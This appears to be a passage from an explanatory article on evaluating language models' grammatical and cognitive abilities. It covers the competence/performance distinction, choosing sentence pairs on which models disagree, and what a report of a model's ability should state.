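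Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. In one example, image-recognition networks labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. Similarly, davinci3 lost its bias towards accepting sentences when Hu and colleagues gave it the same answer options as people.

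Someone could still excuse any failure by appealing to performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) answers that such an excuse needs a plausible explanation of the failure, one that is better than saying the model lacks the ability. Its example is that models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the three pieces "str", "aw" and "berry", so it never sees the individual letters. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the model will do better when spaces separate the letters.

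Firestone gives two cases in which a performance limit did not explain the failure. Chimpanzees can't speak, but perhaps only their mouths prevent it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. In the second case, nine image networks could learn to judge whether one shape was inside another but remained near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Limited eyesight could not explain why people did better, and both groups chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that this difference between people and the networks is probably deep.

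To apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models, we have to decide what counts as performance. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities reflect its competence and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. But larger models often do better when questioned, and sentence probabilities depend on more than grammar. These probabilities are therefore also a kind of performance rather than a direct measure of what a model knows.

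*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three possible explanations for why a model answers questions about other people's beliefs correctly but ignores those beliefs when acting. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Prompts that tell models to consider what others believe improve their behaviour, which supports the second explanation. But such help can also supply the missing step, as Pi and colleagues may have done by stating that Anna recognized the ice cream. Success with help therefore shows only that the model can do the task with that help.

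Millière asks whether researchers should excuse human errors as slips of performance while demanding near-perfect scores from models. Researchers could excuse comparable errors in both or, if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, count the errors of both. Either policy is fair, but it is unfair to compare a model's actual score with the imagined score of an ideal speaker.

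### Choosing items on which models disagree

Random items are good for estimating accuracy but inefficient for finding differences between models, because most are easy or get the same answer from every model. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues instead looked for pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed. They tested nine models of the GPT-2 era and asked 100 people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

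One study first tested language models on 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. On average, two models agreed on 84.5% of the pairs, which left only about 14 that could distinguish them. It found no significant difference between any of the models, even though they ranged from GPT-2 to a program that only counted two-word sequences.

A computer search then found 360 pairs of real sentences on which two models strongly disagreed, and testing these pairs showed many significant differences between models. GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people's choices best. Golan and colleagues also changed words in real sentences to make new pairs on which the models disagreed even more. On these, the weakest models did worse than chance, and every model except GPT-2 predicted people's choices significantly worse than other people did.

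Even GPT-2 made errors such as giving "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a much higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. A linguist would probably not have thought of writing the first. The method has an advantage here, because hand-written items reveal only the weaknesses their writers expect.

The experiment also avoided Clark's fallacy. Golan and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups, gave each group different sentences, and checked whether one model beat another consistently across the groups. A result that depended on a few odd sentences or unusual people would not have been significant.

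Searching for sentence pairs on which models disagree is a good way to decide between two models, or between two explanations of one model's behaviour. For example, a general agreement rule and a habit of matching the verb to the nearest noun make different predictions only when an attractor is present, so a few sentences with attractors are better evidence about which explanation is right than a hundred without them. However, a score on these pairs doesn't estimate how often a model is right about ordinary sentences, because the search deliberately collects unusual ones. The search also misses errors that all the models share.

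### What a claim about an ability should report

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles about language model tests, all from leading conferences. It focuses on whether a test measures the ability it names (construct validity) and calls for better reporting standards. Researchers who claim that a model has a linguistic ability should first state which sentences the claim covers. "The model knows agreement" could refer to common verbs right after their subjects or to every English verb in every structure, and the same data might support the narrower claim and refute the broader one.

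Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the items, whether they dropped any, and whether they selected any because a model had failed on them. Miller recommends publishing the number of items, the number of groups they come from, and the standard error. For minimal pairs, this means reporting the number of frames and different critical words as well as the number of pairs.

A claim about a model's performance should state the scoring method, because a model can pass under one method and fail under another. It should also state the exact model version, the prompt, and the number of runs. Researchers who compare a model with people should give people the same items and as similar a task as possible, and should report the spread of their answers as well as the average.

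When two models take the same test, researchers should compare them item by item. This removes much of the variation due to item difficulty, so if the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance of the estimated difference. It also shows whether two models with the same average fail the same items.

An invented example shows how much these details can change a claim. "The model is 80% accurate on agreement" might become:

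| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model favours the correct form of common English verbs when a phrase separates subject and verb. |
| Items | 1,000 pairs from 10 hand-written frames, with the same 100 verbs in each |
| Scoring | Probability of the verb form, with no prompt |
| Result for these items | 80% |
| Likely range for similar frames | About 62% to 98%, if the correlation within frames is 0.5 |
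| People | Accuracy of 30 native speakers choosing between the same pairs |
| Failures | Results for every frame and verb, with disputed items marked |

The range is approximate because it doesn't account for how hard it is to estimate variation from only 10 frames, or for the repeated use of the same verbs. The results for each frame and verb are the most useful for studying inconsistency, because a score of 80% could mean that the model handles eight frames perfectly and fails the other two, that it handles 80 verbs perfectly and fails the other 20, or that its failures are scattered across both.
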